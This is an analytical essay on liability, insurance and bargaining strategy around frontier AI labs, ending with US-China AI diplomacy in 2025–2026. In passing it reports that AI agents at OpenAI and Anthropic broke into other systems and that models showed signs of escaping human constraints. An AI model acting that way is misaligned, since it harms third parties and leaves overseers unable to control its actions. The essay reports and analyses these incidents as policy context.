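Many insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude certain injuries and damage arising from generative AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns of a "wave of AI exclusion templates" and calls for regulators to step in before these clauses become entrenched. A hospital with such a clause in its policy might have to pay the costs itself if an AI system injured a patient.

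The hospital might then try to recover the money from the lab. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of another party without limit. For customers who have one, this is valuable protection against a small accident, but in a catastrophe they would compete with the victims for whatever Anthropic had left.

### The state and people who get nothing

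Governments often pay for rescue and rebuilding when a disaster costs more than any company can pay, but they are not obliged to compensate every victim in full. The money also comes from taxpayers, who may be victims themselves. A US relief programme might not cover people in other countries.

Some people would get nothing from anyone. They might be unable to show which company's model harmed them, or live in a country whose government can't afford relief. Others might lose income without suffering injury or property damage, and negligence law often gives them no claim.

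The public could also lose money even without an accident. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's private share sale was somewhat circular because its buyers included Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing power to AI developers. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain payments could trigger defaults elsewhere. If AI earned less than lenders expected, banks and pension funds could lose money, and a government might feel it had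 to rescue them. Fixed payments also give a lab a reason not to slow down, because its bills would continue even if its revenue fell.

### What victims must prove in court

To collect damages, a victim usually has to win a lawsuit or have a strong enough case to get a settlement. Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

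Strict liability is easier for victims, who can rarely find out what a lab should have done differently. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence is a better standard for general-purpose AI, partly because it takes more account of the benefits AI brings to people other than its developer. To make negligence easier to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a crime, a jury should be able to hear the case without further evidence that the developer was careless. Under that rule, Hugging Face could bring a case over July's break-in without first showing which of OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

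Negligence can also work better than strict liability against a judgment-proof lab. If a precaution costing $0.9 billion would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% for the lab with $100 billion, it would save the public $2.5 billion on average. Under strict liability, the lab's expected loss would fall only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so it would not pay for the precaution. Under negligence, a lab that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so spending $0.9 billion would save it the full $1 billion expected loss. This works only if the lab expects a court to recognise which precautions were reasonable, and that is difficult to judge when the technology changes every few months.

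Courts have only begun to decide how these rules apply to AI. The early suits that Ramakrishnan lists include four by families who blame chatbots for suicides, two against OpenAI and two against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in one of the Character.AI cases to proceed. These cases concern harm to a company's own users, so they may settle little about who is liable when an AI agent harms a stranger.

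Even a company that has caused no catastrophe can run out of money. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company said the winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million. Anyone it still owed damages would have to share what was left with its other creditors.

Liability can also discourage a lab from looking for danger. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models when it searched old transcripts, and a lab that feared lawsuits might prefer not to search. Chakravorti notes that the company warns investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some ways perverse, and that governments or neutral experts need to check labs' safety work before harm occurs.

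### Ways to make more of the loss count

Other proposals are meant to make labs pay for more of the harm they might cause. The table shows how several rules would apply to the lab with $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, assuming that victims win their cases and insurers charge exactly the expected cost of a claim.

| Rule | Expected cost to the lab | Most that victims could receive |
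|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Negligence | $1 billion if careless, nothing if careful | $100 billion if careless, nothing if careful |
| Strict liability plus extra damages after a smaller accident | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Compulsory insurance for $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 billion |
| Shared residual liability with two equally rich rivals | $1 billion, plus $1 billion for each rival | $300 billion |

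Adding extra damages after a smaller accident is the only rule in the table that could deter a lab from risking extinction. Ramakrishnan cites a forthcoming paper by the law professor Gabriel Weil, who argues for combining strict liability with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. If a small accident reveals that the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable disaster, the court would also charge the lab for creating that risk. In the example, the possible damage exceeds what the lab could pay by $400 billion, which leaves $4 billion of expected harm unpaid. If the lab's conduct also has a 20% chance of causing a related small accident, the court could add $20 billion to the damages for that accident. The lab would then expect to pay an extra 20% × $20 billion, or $4 billion, which covers the unpaid expected harm.

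The idea works only if a small accident comes first and the lab can pay the punitive damages. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct and rarely let them exceed nine times the actual loss. Hugging Face's direct losses were probably small, so even nine times that amount might be trivial to OpenAI.

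Compulsory insurance replaces a remote chance of ruin with a regular premium, which an insurer can lower when the lab takes more care. An insurer may also have better reasons to prevent accidents than any one lab. A post by the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets no reward for protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. Similarly, an insurer that covered several labs would benefit from safety research that all of them could use. But if insurers can offer only $50 billion of cover, the lab still faces less than a third of the expected harm. Insurers might also compete for customers by asking too few questions.

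Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible one can't. The lab's own expected cost stays at $1 billion, but each of its two rivals would also expect to lose $1 billion from its gamble, so together they should be willing to spend up to $2 billion to make it safer. In race models, part of the danger comes from labs ignoring one another's losses, and this rule would make those losses harder to ignore. Friedman expects companies to respond by sharing safety tools, auditing one another or setting up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done.

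Friedman argues that having rivals pay part of the bill need not make a lab less careful, because they would pay only after the lab had exhausted its own money. He adds that judgment-proof firms, which cannot cover the damages they owe, already take excessive risks at the public's expense, whereas rivals would have the motive and expertise to object to such risks.

That is a good answer as long as rivals can see what a lab is doing. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in a dispute over sensitive information suggests that labs won't readily give one another that access. Friedman would set each firm's share by its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue, but none of those measures falls when a lab takes more care. A disaster caused by one company's AI could also wipe out much of the value of the others, just when they had to pay. The scheme also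 depends on courts holding the company that caused the disaster liable.

### How the US insures nuclear accidents

The owners of American nuclear power plants already share liability for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires them to buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the scheme must contribute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum contribution at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total. The insurance brings this to $15.5 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge would bring it to about $16.3 billion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* likewise gives a total of more than $16 billion.

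The act shows that competitors can accept responsibility for one another's accidents and that a government can arrange the money in advance. But it caps the industry's liability, which the NRC writes helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. The owner at fault makes the same maximum contribution per reactor as every other owner, so the scheme does little to punish carelessness. The US relies mainly on licences and inspections to do that, and it has no equivalent licences or inspections for AI training runs.

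Copying the nuclear amounts for AI could leave the public worse off. If Congress capped the industry's total liability at $15.5 billion, the example gamble would have an expected cost of $155 million for all the labs together, compared with $1 billion for one lab under ordinary strict liability. Victims of the $500 billion disaster could receive at most $15.5 billion instead of $100 billion, although they might get it faster and with less need to prove fault.

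CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal backstop, introduced in stages, for AI losses too large for private insurers. It also calls for a federal database of AI incidents so that insurers can learn how frequent and how large losses are. A backstop would be fairer to taxpayers if labs paid for it in advance and it did not cap what they owe. If three labs with $100 billion each shared liability for the $500 billion disaster, the state would cover the remaining $200 billion, and a fair charge for a 1% risk of that would be $2 billion. If the state charged nothing, it would be subsidizing the labs' gamble by that amount.

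## Whether a lab's risk-taking can strengthen its government's bargaining position

A government that bears part of a lab's risk might hope to use that risk to win concessions from other countries. Theorists of nuclear crises have long argued that a danger shared by two countries can help one of them get its way. By the same reasoning, a country that fears the harm American labs might cause could offer Washington concessions in return for slowing them down. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that Washington could slow them down.

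### Schelling's competition in risk-taking

A country that began an all-out nuclear war over a small dispute would probably destroy itself, so its rival has good reason to doubt a threat to do so. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) suggested that the country could threaten to create a risk of war instead.

Schelling imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first person rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row, and the first never has to choose to drown. In Schelling's purest example, a black box contains a roulette wheel that spins every day, with a small, known chance of setting off total war. The owner proves to the rival that the box will run until the rival meets certain demands, and that the owner can't stop it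 before then.

Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not fully control. When both sides do this, they raise the shared danger until one gives way. He called this a competition in risk-taking.

The danger has to be small enough for the threatener to tolerate, because the disaster might happen before the rival complies. One of Schelling's examples is a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week the rival refuses. He also warned against taking comfort from survival, since surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the next round is safer.

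A lab's race for customers could put pressure on a foreign government by creating a danger that nobody intended. Schelling thought a country's ordinary precautions in a crisis could work the same way, pressuring its rival by raising the risk of accidental war, even if the country had no such plan. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a similar case, in which states fight a conventional war over something they want and risk it turning nuclear by accident.

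In the standard models of brinkmanship, the side with more resolve wins, meaning the side that would run the higher risk before giving way, and military strength hardly matters. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds military strength to the model because leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off in which using more force improved their position but also made events more likely to get out of hand. The Saltzman Institute's *Robert Powell Delivers Fifth Annual Kenneth N. Waltz Lecture* describes every move in the model as a choice between a stronger bargaining position and a lower chance of full-scale conflict. One of Powell's main results is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

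Powell's trade-off resembles one in AI, where a more capable model may give a country more power but also add to the danger. In his model, however, a state decides how much force to use and can hold back when it meets a determined opponent. If private labs set the pace of AI development, their government runs the risk but cannot adjust it.

### Bargaining strength from having no choice

Losing control can be an advantage in bargaining. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes a binding bet with someone else, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. If the seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house at that price.

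Negotiators can get the same effect from other people. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. American diplomats can take a firmer line if a law limits what they may concede and Congress won't meet again in time to change it. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) argues that a country gains from having an ally or a military commander who might act rashly. After the Cuban missile crisis, many US senators were angry that President Kennedy had not gone further. The book's chapter "The Art of Commitment" suggests that their anger may have helped convince Moscow that Kennedy's patience had political limits.

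The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), called such negotiations two-level games, because leaders who need approval at home for an international agreement have to bargain with foreign governments and their own constituents at the same time. The fewer agreements their constituents would accept, the more the leaders can ask of the other side. But if too few are acceptable, there may be none that both countries can approve. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, which failed for lack of support at home.

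A government can also sign an agreement in good faith and then find that it can't carry it out, which Putnam called involuntary defection. This is the main problem with treating a lab's risk-taking as a source of bargaining strength. A hostile legislature can reject a treaty before anyone relies on it, but a lab could make the treaty worthless afterwards by continuing the work it restricts.

### What a shared danger needs to work as leverage

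Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps a rival from doing something, from "compellence", which makes a rival act. A country can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to start the danger itself and end it when the rival complies. Compellence works only if the rival can see the danger, fears it, knows what it has to do, and believes that doing it will end the danger. Risk-taking by private labs meets the first two conditions in part and the last two hardly at all.

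A foreign government can learn a lot about American labs from the outside. Satellites show their data centres, and the labs published long accounts of the break-ins by their agents. But a rival can't easily see a training run or how a lab uses an unreleased model. In July, OpenAI itself took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI systems as they would planes or missiles, and that estimates of what the systems can do are often wrong. A rival could therefore miss a serious danger or be alarmed by a minor one.

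Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no experience of it. Those who take it seriously may fear an outcome that doesn't encourage them to settle. A single training run could cause both the fear that American AI will escape control, which gives a government a reason to settle, and the fear that it will work and make the US dominant, which gives a government a reason to build its own faster or to attack.

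Leaders' temperaments add to the uncertainty. In an article on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, McDermott stresses that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk and their emotional self-control, and can never be sure what their opponents are thinking. The same danger might persuade one leader to negotiate and make another more defiant.

A lab that races also makes no demand of a foreign government. It trains its next model to win customers or to reach AGI first, and it has no reason to stop because that government has cut a tariff. The lab's own government would have to set the terms, and Schelling warned that terms are much harder to state for compellence than for deterrence. A demand to "go back," unlike "stay where you are," leaves open how far. The rival must also be able to comply in time. Schelling wrote that it makes no sense to threaten Cuba with bombing next Thursday unless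 the Russians are out by next month. Demanding a treaty that takes years to negotiate has the same flaw if dangerous capabilities are only months away.

The hardest condition to meet is that giving way must end the danger. A threat such as "One more step and I shoot" works only if the person threatened believes that stopping will save them. Washington would have to stop several companies at once, and it has no legal power to stop a training run. If it had an 80% chance of stopping each of three labs, and these chances were independent, it would stop all three only about half the time. Some dangers would also remain after the labs stopped, since nobody can recall a model that thieves have already copied.

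The owner of Schelling's black box cannot stop it, which makes the threat believable, but the box reliably switches off once the rival complies. A government is similarly unable to stop a private lab's risk-taking, but the rival's compliance does not end the danger.

### How control over the lab changes a rival's choice

A made-up example shows how much the switch matters. Suppose a rival gets 10 if it holds out and nothing goes wrong, 4 if it concedes and nothing goes wrong, and −90 if an American lab causes a disaster. If the chance of disaster is *p* as long as the lab keeps racing, holding out is worth

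(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 90 = 10 − 100*p*.

If conceding is certain to stop the lab, it is worth 4. The rival should then concede once *p* exceeds 6%.

Now suppose that the US government can stop the lab only with probability *s*. After a concession, the chance of disaster is still (1 − *s*)*p*, so conceding is worth

4 − 94(1 − *s*)*p*.

The rival does better by conceding than by holding out when *p* is more than 6/(6 + 94*s*), where *s* is the government's chance of stopping the lab. If that chance is 30%, the rival concedes only if the danger exceeds 17.5%. If the government can never stop the lab, the rival faces the same danger whatever it does, so it holds out for 10 at any *p*.

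A worse potential disaster does not help a government that has no control over the lab. If the rival's loss were 900 instead of 90, a government that was certain to be able to stop the lab would get its concession at a risk of only 0.7%, but one that could not stop the lab would still get nothing. The cost of disaster cancels out here for the same reason as in the "suicide region" model, where a firm is sure that its competitor will go ahead.

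The US government is exposed to the same disaster. Its assumed payoffs are 10 if the rival concedes, 4 if the US concedes, and −90 in a disaster. The table shows how it would do if the danger were just high enough to make the rival concede.

| Chance of stopping the lab | Danger at which the rival concedes | Danger left after the concession | Expected result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
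| 100% | 6% | 0% | 10 |
| 80% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 11.3% | 5.7% | 4.3 |
| 30% | 17.5% | 12.3% | −2.3 |
| 10% | 39% | 35% | −25 |
| 0% | Never | – | – |

If the government has only a 30% chance of stopping the lab, it wins the concession, but its expected outcome is worth −2.3. A perfectly safe lab and a bad deal would be worth 4. With these numbers, a dangerous lab is worth having as leverage only if the government has at least about an even chance of stopping it.

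The figures are invented, and real governments don't know *p*. The model also leaves out dangers from the rival's own labs, which would continue after a deal that bound only the Americans. The rival's choice depends on what it believes about *s*, so a government with complete control over its labs would have no leverage if it had persuaded everyone that it couldn't control them.

### "We cannot hold them back, so settle now"

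The best argument that uncontrolled labs give the US government leverage is that it could tell a rival that Congress has given it no power to stop these companies, that they keep moving faster, and that the rival should agree to limits now. The message would be believable because it is mostly true. The government need not want the danger or add to it. Schelling also observed that weak governments sometimes get help that others would refuse if those governments could manage alone.

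A government that can't stop its labs today might still be able to stop them after a deal, because the deal itself could increase its control. Opponents of limits on American labs argue that China would go ahead regardless. If China had accepted the same limits, that argument would lose much of its force, and Congress might pass a law that it now rejects. The chance of stopping the labs could be 30% without a deal and 80% with one. A rival should base its decision on the 80%, so a danger of 7.4% would be enough to make it concede.

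Putnam's opening example of this is the 1978 Bonn summit, where Western governments agreed to economic measures that some of their own officials already favoured but had been unable to get through at home. Foreign demands helped those officials get the measures adopted. A government could write a link between foreign and domestic policy into law by requiring limits on its labs as soon as the rival adopts equivalent ones. It would then be unable to restrain its labs before the rival acted and obliged to do so afterwards, much like the owner of Schelling's box.

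This is a respectable argument for using the labs' speed to reach an agreement on AI. It is a much weaker argument for using that speed to win something else, such as a concession on trade or territory. Congress might accept limits on American labs if Chinese labs accepted them too, but a lower tariff would not ease concern about China going ahead.

A rival government can also withhold concessions and wait if it expects Congress to regulate the lab for domestic reasons. An uncontrolled lab endangers Americans at least as much as anyone else, and most of them already tell pollsters that they want safety standards even if AI develops more slowly. Schelling recognised this weakness in any danger that the threatener can stop, because the opponent may hold firm in the hope that the threatener will back down first.

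### How uncontrolled labs can weaken a government

A rival that believes the US government can't control its labs may see little point in negotiating with it. In Schelling's house example, the seller can instead find the person who took the buyer's bet and pay them a small sum to cancel it. A foreign government could similarly deal with the lab directly. It could offer the lab access to its market, recruit the lab's staff, steal its models or sabotage its computers, and Washington would have little say in the result.

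The lab also makes a poor bargaining agent. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a private motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. But the insurer wants the settlement and drops the lawsuit when the other side pays. If a rival makes a concession to the US government, the lab gets nothing and has no reason to stop taking risks.

Both governments can claim at once that they are unable to stop their labs. Schelling warned that two negotiators who have each bound themselves to a position may be unable to reach any agreement. When a house sale fails this way, the buyer and seller lose a deal, but two countries with racing labs would also still face the danger from the race. The claim may also be less convincing from a government known to control its companies closely, since its rival would assume it could stop them.

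Companies can mislead their own government about a rival. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Some of those who spread the idea probably believe it, and it could be true even though it suits the companies. But a government that relies on its labs to say how fast a rival is moving could badly misjudge how much pressure the rival feels.

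Leverage can also make the labs military targets. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the claim that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. If other countries believe that, they have a strong reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the work is finished. Keeping the research secret gives rivals more reason to use force, but if foreign spies can steal it, the leader gains little by racing.

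Rendall and colleagues agree that states have started wars to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but see reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may not take the threat seriously, an attack might not end the programme, and the US and China both have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be much more likely if it became evident that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A lab provides that kind of evidence when it publicises how much its AI is speeding up its research.

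### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 three Americans proposed using the threat of attacks on AI projects to maintain a stable peace. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They feared that officials in a race would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

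Under MAIM, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, each state threatens to disrupt any project aimed at superintelligence. A state would start with covert sabotage, could escalate to open cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expects others to disrupt its project, none has much reason to start one.

MAIM is closer to another of Powell's models than to brinkmanship. In *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, Powell (1989) studied states that inflict limited damage on each other to make the threat of further punishment more believable. He found that they tend to prefer smaller, less destructive options. A state practising MAIM would likewise begin by corrupting a training run, and would not need to raise the risk of nuclear war to make its threat believable.

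Private labs fit this scheme better than they fit Schelling's. A state that can disable a data centre does not need the lab's government to promise anything, so it does not matter whether that government can control the lab. The threat of losing a data centre may also deter managers who are used to talk of extinction, because their company would lose billions of dollars and its place in the AI race.

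But a threat deters only people who know about it and have the power to comply. Under MAIM, a foreign state's warning would have to reach the managers who approve training runs, and it might come through spies or diplomats who never speak to them. Each private lab adds more people whom the warning must reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the important parties must already share the belief that a project beyond some point is intolerable, and that in nuclear crises there is always a danger that someone "doesn't get the word".

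The lab's government would then have to decide whether sabotage of a company was a crime or an attack on the country. If nobody knows how it would decide, the saboteur can't tell how far the conflict might spread. The saboteur might also hit the wrong project, because a lab can use the same data centre both to serve ordinary customers and to train its most advanced model.

Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that as labs protect themselves against hackers and spies, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. Anthropic's six-week delay was partly meant to improve this protection, which could make a bombing more likely under MAIM.

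Any such arrangement would probably be temporary, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power and may eventually be able to spread the work over many small sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study if disaster or domination by a rival looks close, because a temporary halt could give safety researchers time. But Rendall and colleagues, who include both of them, write that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. They also cite an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

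Deterrence also requires an assurance that a state will leave its rival alone if the rival stays within the limits. Schelling stressed that someone who expects an attack anyway has more reason to strike first. A lab could comply with MAIM only if it knew which training runs were acceptable. Leading labs openly discuss building superintelligence and expect to reach it by improving the products they already sell, so it is hard to say where the forbidden project would begin.

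### A problem of trust instead of a contest of nerve

Katzke and Futerman think that frightening the rival is the wrong aim. They argue that governments that understand the dangers of racing are in a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, where each lacks only confidence that the other will hold back. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

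Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is more than about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections don't have to be perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, though, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from less favourable numbers. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff if both race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring domination.

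With these values, a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore do slightly better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell readers to focus on the order of the values, not their exact size. Their case for restraint depends heavily on how one country's racing affects whether its rival races, which the values leave out.

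A government can also accept a risk of extinction because it fears a rival more. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. It considers China building superintelligence equally bad whether or not China keeps control. This government would go ahead. If inspections lowered the 20% to below 10%, it would decide not to build, even though the technology was just as dangerous.

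In a contest of nerve, a government might benefit from having labs it can't hold back, if the rival gives way, but in a trust dilemma those labs only make the rival less confident that the government will keep its word. Suppose the US government sincerely wants to hold back but has only a 30% chance of stopping its labs. The rival can then be at most 30% confident in American restraint. That is enough for the rival to hold back too under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, but not if the payoff for mutual restraint is 3.

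The trust view seems more accurate if both governments fear losing control of AI, and the contest of nerve would fit better if one were much more afraid than the other. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed about superintelligence, which may be true of few governments. They also assume that states are the ones building it, but a government that has no say over its labs can't choose to hold back.

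Private labs complicate inspection too. Katzke and Futerman cite arms control research finding that treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and can check compliance without learning other secrets. They think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail both tests, because armies and businesses use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, since building it would take enormous data centres that an inspector could distinguish from most civilian projects. To limit what inspectors might learn, a state could keep those data centres separate from the computers that run its military AI.

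Offering a rival inspections is less promising if superintelligence grows out of commercial products. An inspector at a frontier lab would find the same chips and many of the same staff working on both a customer's chatbot and the company's most advanced model. The company would also worry about its trade secrets, regardless of how its government viewed the military ones. A government can't offer a rival this kind of inspection unless it first has the right to inspect the lab.

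## What US-China dealings in 2025 and 2026 show

If the speed of American labs gave Washington leverage over Beijing, what the two governments traded should show some trace of it. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping struck a trade deal in South Korea in autumn 2025. In 2026 they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI came up at each meeting.

### What the two presidents traded

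China's biggest concessions were on minerals, drugs and trade. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), Beijing agreed to halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients to the US, all but eliminate its export controls on rare earths, and stop retaliating against American chip companies. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China had introduced the rare-earth controls in response to Trump's tariffs. Lifting them therefore mostly undid China's own retaliation.

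The next two meetings produced trade bodies, a plan for tariff cuts and better communication about AI risks, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

| Meeting | Trade and other terms | Terms on AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2025 | China: fentanyl, rare earths, chip companies. US: lower tariffs | None announced |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Both: a Board of Trade | Both: talks on AI |
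| Washington, September 2026 | China: coal purchases, controls on two more fentanyl ingredients. Both: lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods each way | Both: a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | None announced | Both, by the American account: humans take part in military decisions |

None of these accounts links a concession to how fast American labs were moving. The absence of such a link is only moderate evidence, because governments publish little of what their negotiators say. Trump's words are stronger evidence. During the September visit, he said that everything about AI development should stay as it was, according to n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026). Beijing could hardly trade concessions for a slowdown that the president had publicly refused.

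China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among eight results. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to the incident channel. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models.

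The channel will depend on how labs behave, since Washington can only warn Beijing about incidents it has heard of. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic discovered one break-in by its models seven months after it happened.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer and reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The two governments' accounts had also differed in September.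 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's official list still called it AI. Officials should therefore be careful about treating Bessent's version as a Chinese promise.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington put pressure on China by tightening Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The US government controls export licences, so it can keep a promise to ease them, but it can't make a reliable promise about a lab's training runs. This pressure may be weakening, though. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence, as it tried to build its own.

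Negotiators could in principle exchange limits on AI for tariff cuts. An analysis from Fudan University in May noted that the trade teams were handling AI, and those teams held the September dialogue during their trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). But a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen described AI and chip controls as contentious and farm trade as relatively easy, which suggests that AI was more an obstacle to a deal than a concession to offer in one.

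### What alarmed Beijing

Fear of American AI could still have made China more willing to talk. On 21 July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would cover the risks from both countries' increasingly powerful models. This links the talks to what labs in both countries were building. News of OpenAI's rogue agents can't have prompted the plan, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start talks, and OpenAI only announced the agents' part in the break-in on 21 July.

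Anthropic's Claude Mythos fits the dates better. Newsday (2026) reports that after the company announced the model in April, Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street executives about its apparent ability to find software flaws. Trump and Xi discussed AI the next month. But this shows alarm in Washington, and the leverage argument depends on alarm in Beijing.

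Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media claimed the US asked for talks because it feared losing its advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. State media would have reason to say this whatever Chinese leaders privately believed. But if those leaders did see the request as a sign of weakness, they had little reason to make concessions in exchange for American restraint.

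Warnings from people inside the labs reached China. ifeng's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) gave Chinese readers a long account of the essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, including his admission that no lab has solved how to monitor and align advanced AI. Warnings from Anthropic's researchers also drew attention there, but The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, so the American researchers may have strengthened an existing concern.

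In mid-November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI's aims could diverge from what people want, and humanity might not survive. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks no Chinese outlet of such standing has used stronger words about existential risk.

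The essay contains no offer to the US, and jacquesthibs notes that it doesn't call for slowing down and may express only the journal's view. The best-known models to have escaped their constraints by then were American, so incidents at American labs may well have influenced the essay. If so, the labs alarmed Beijing by losing control of their models, not necessarily by moving fast.

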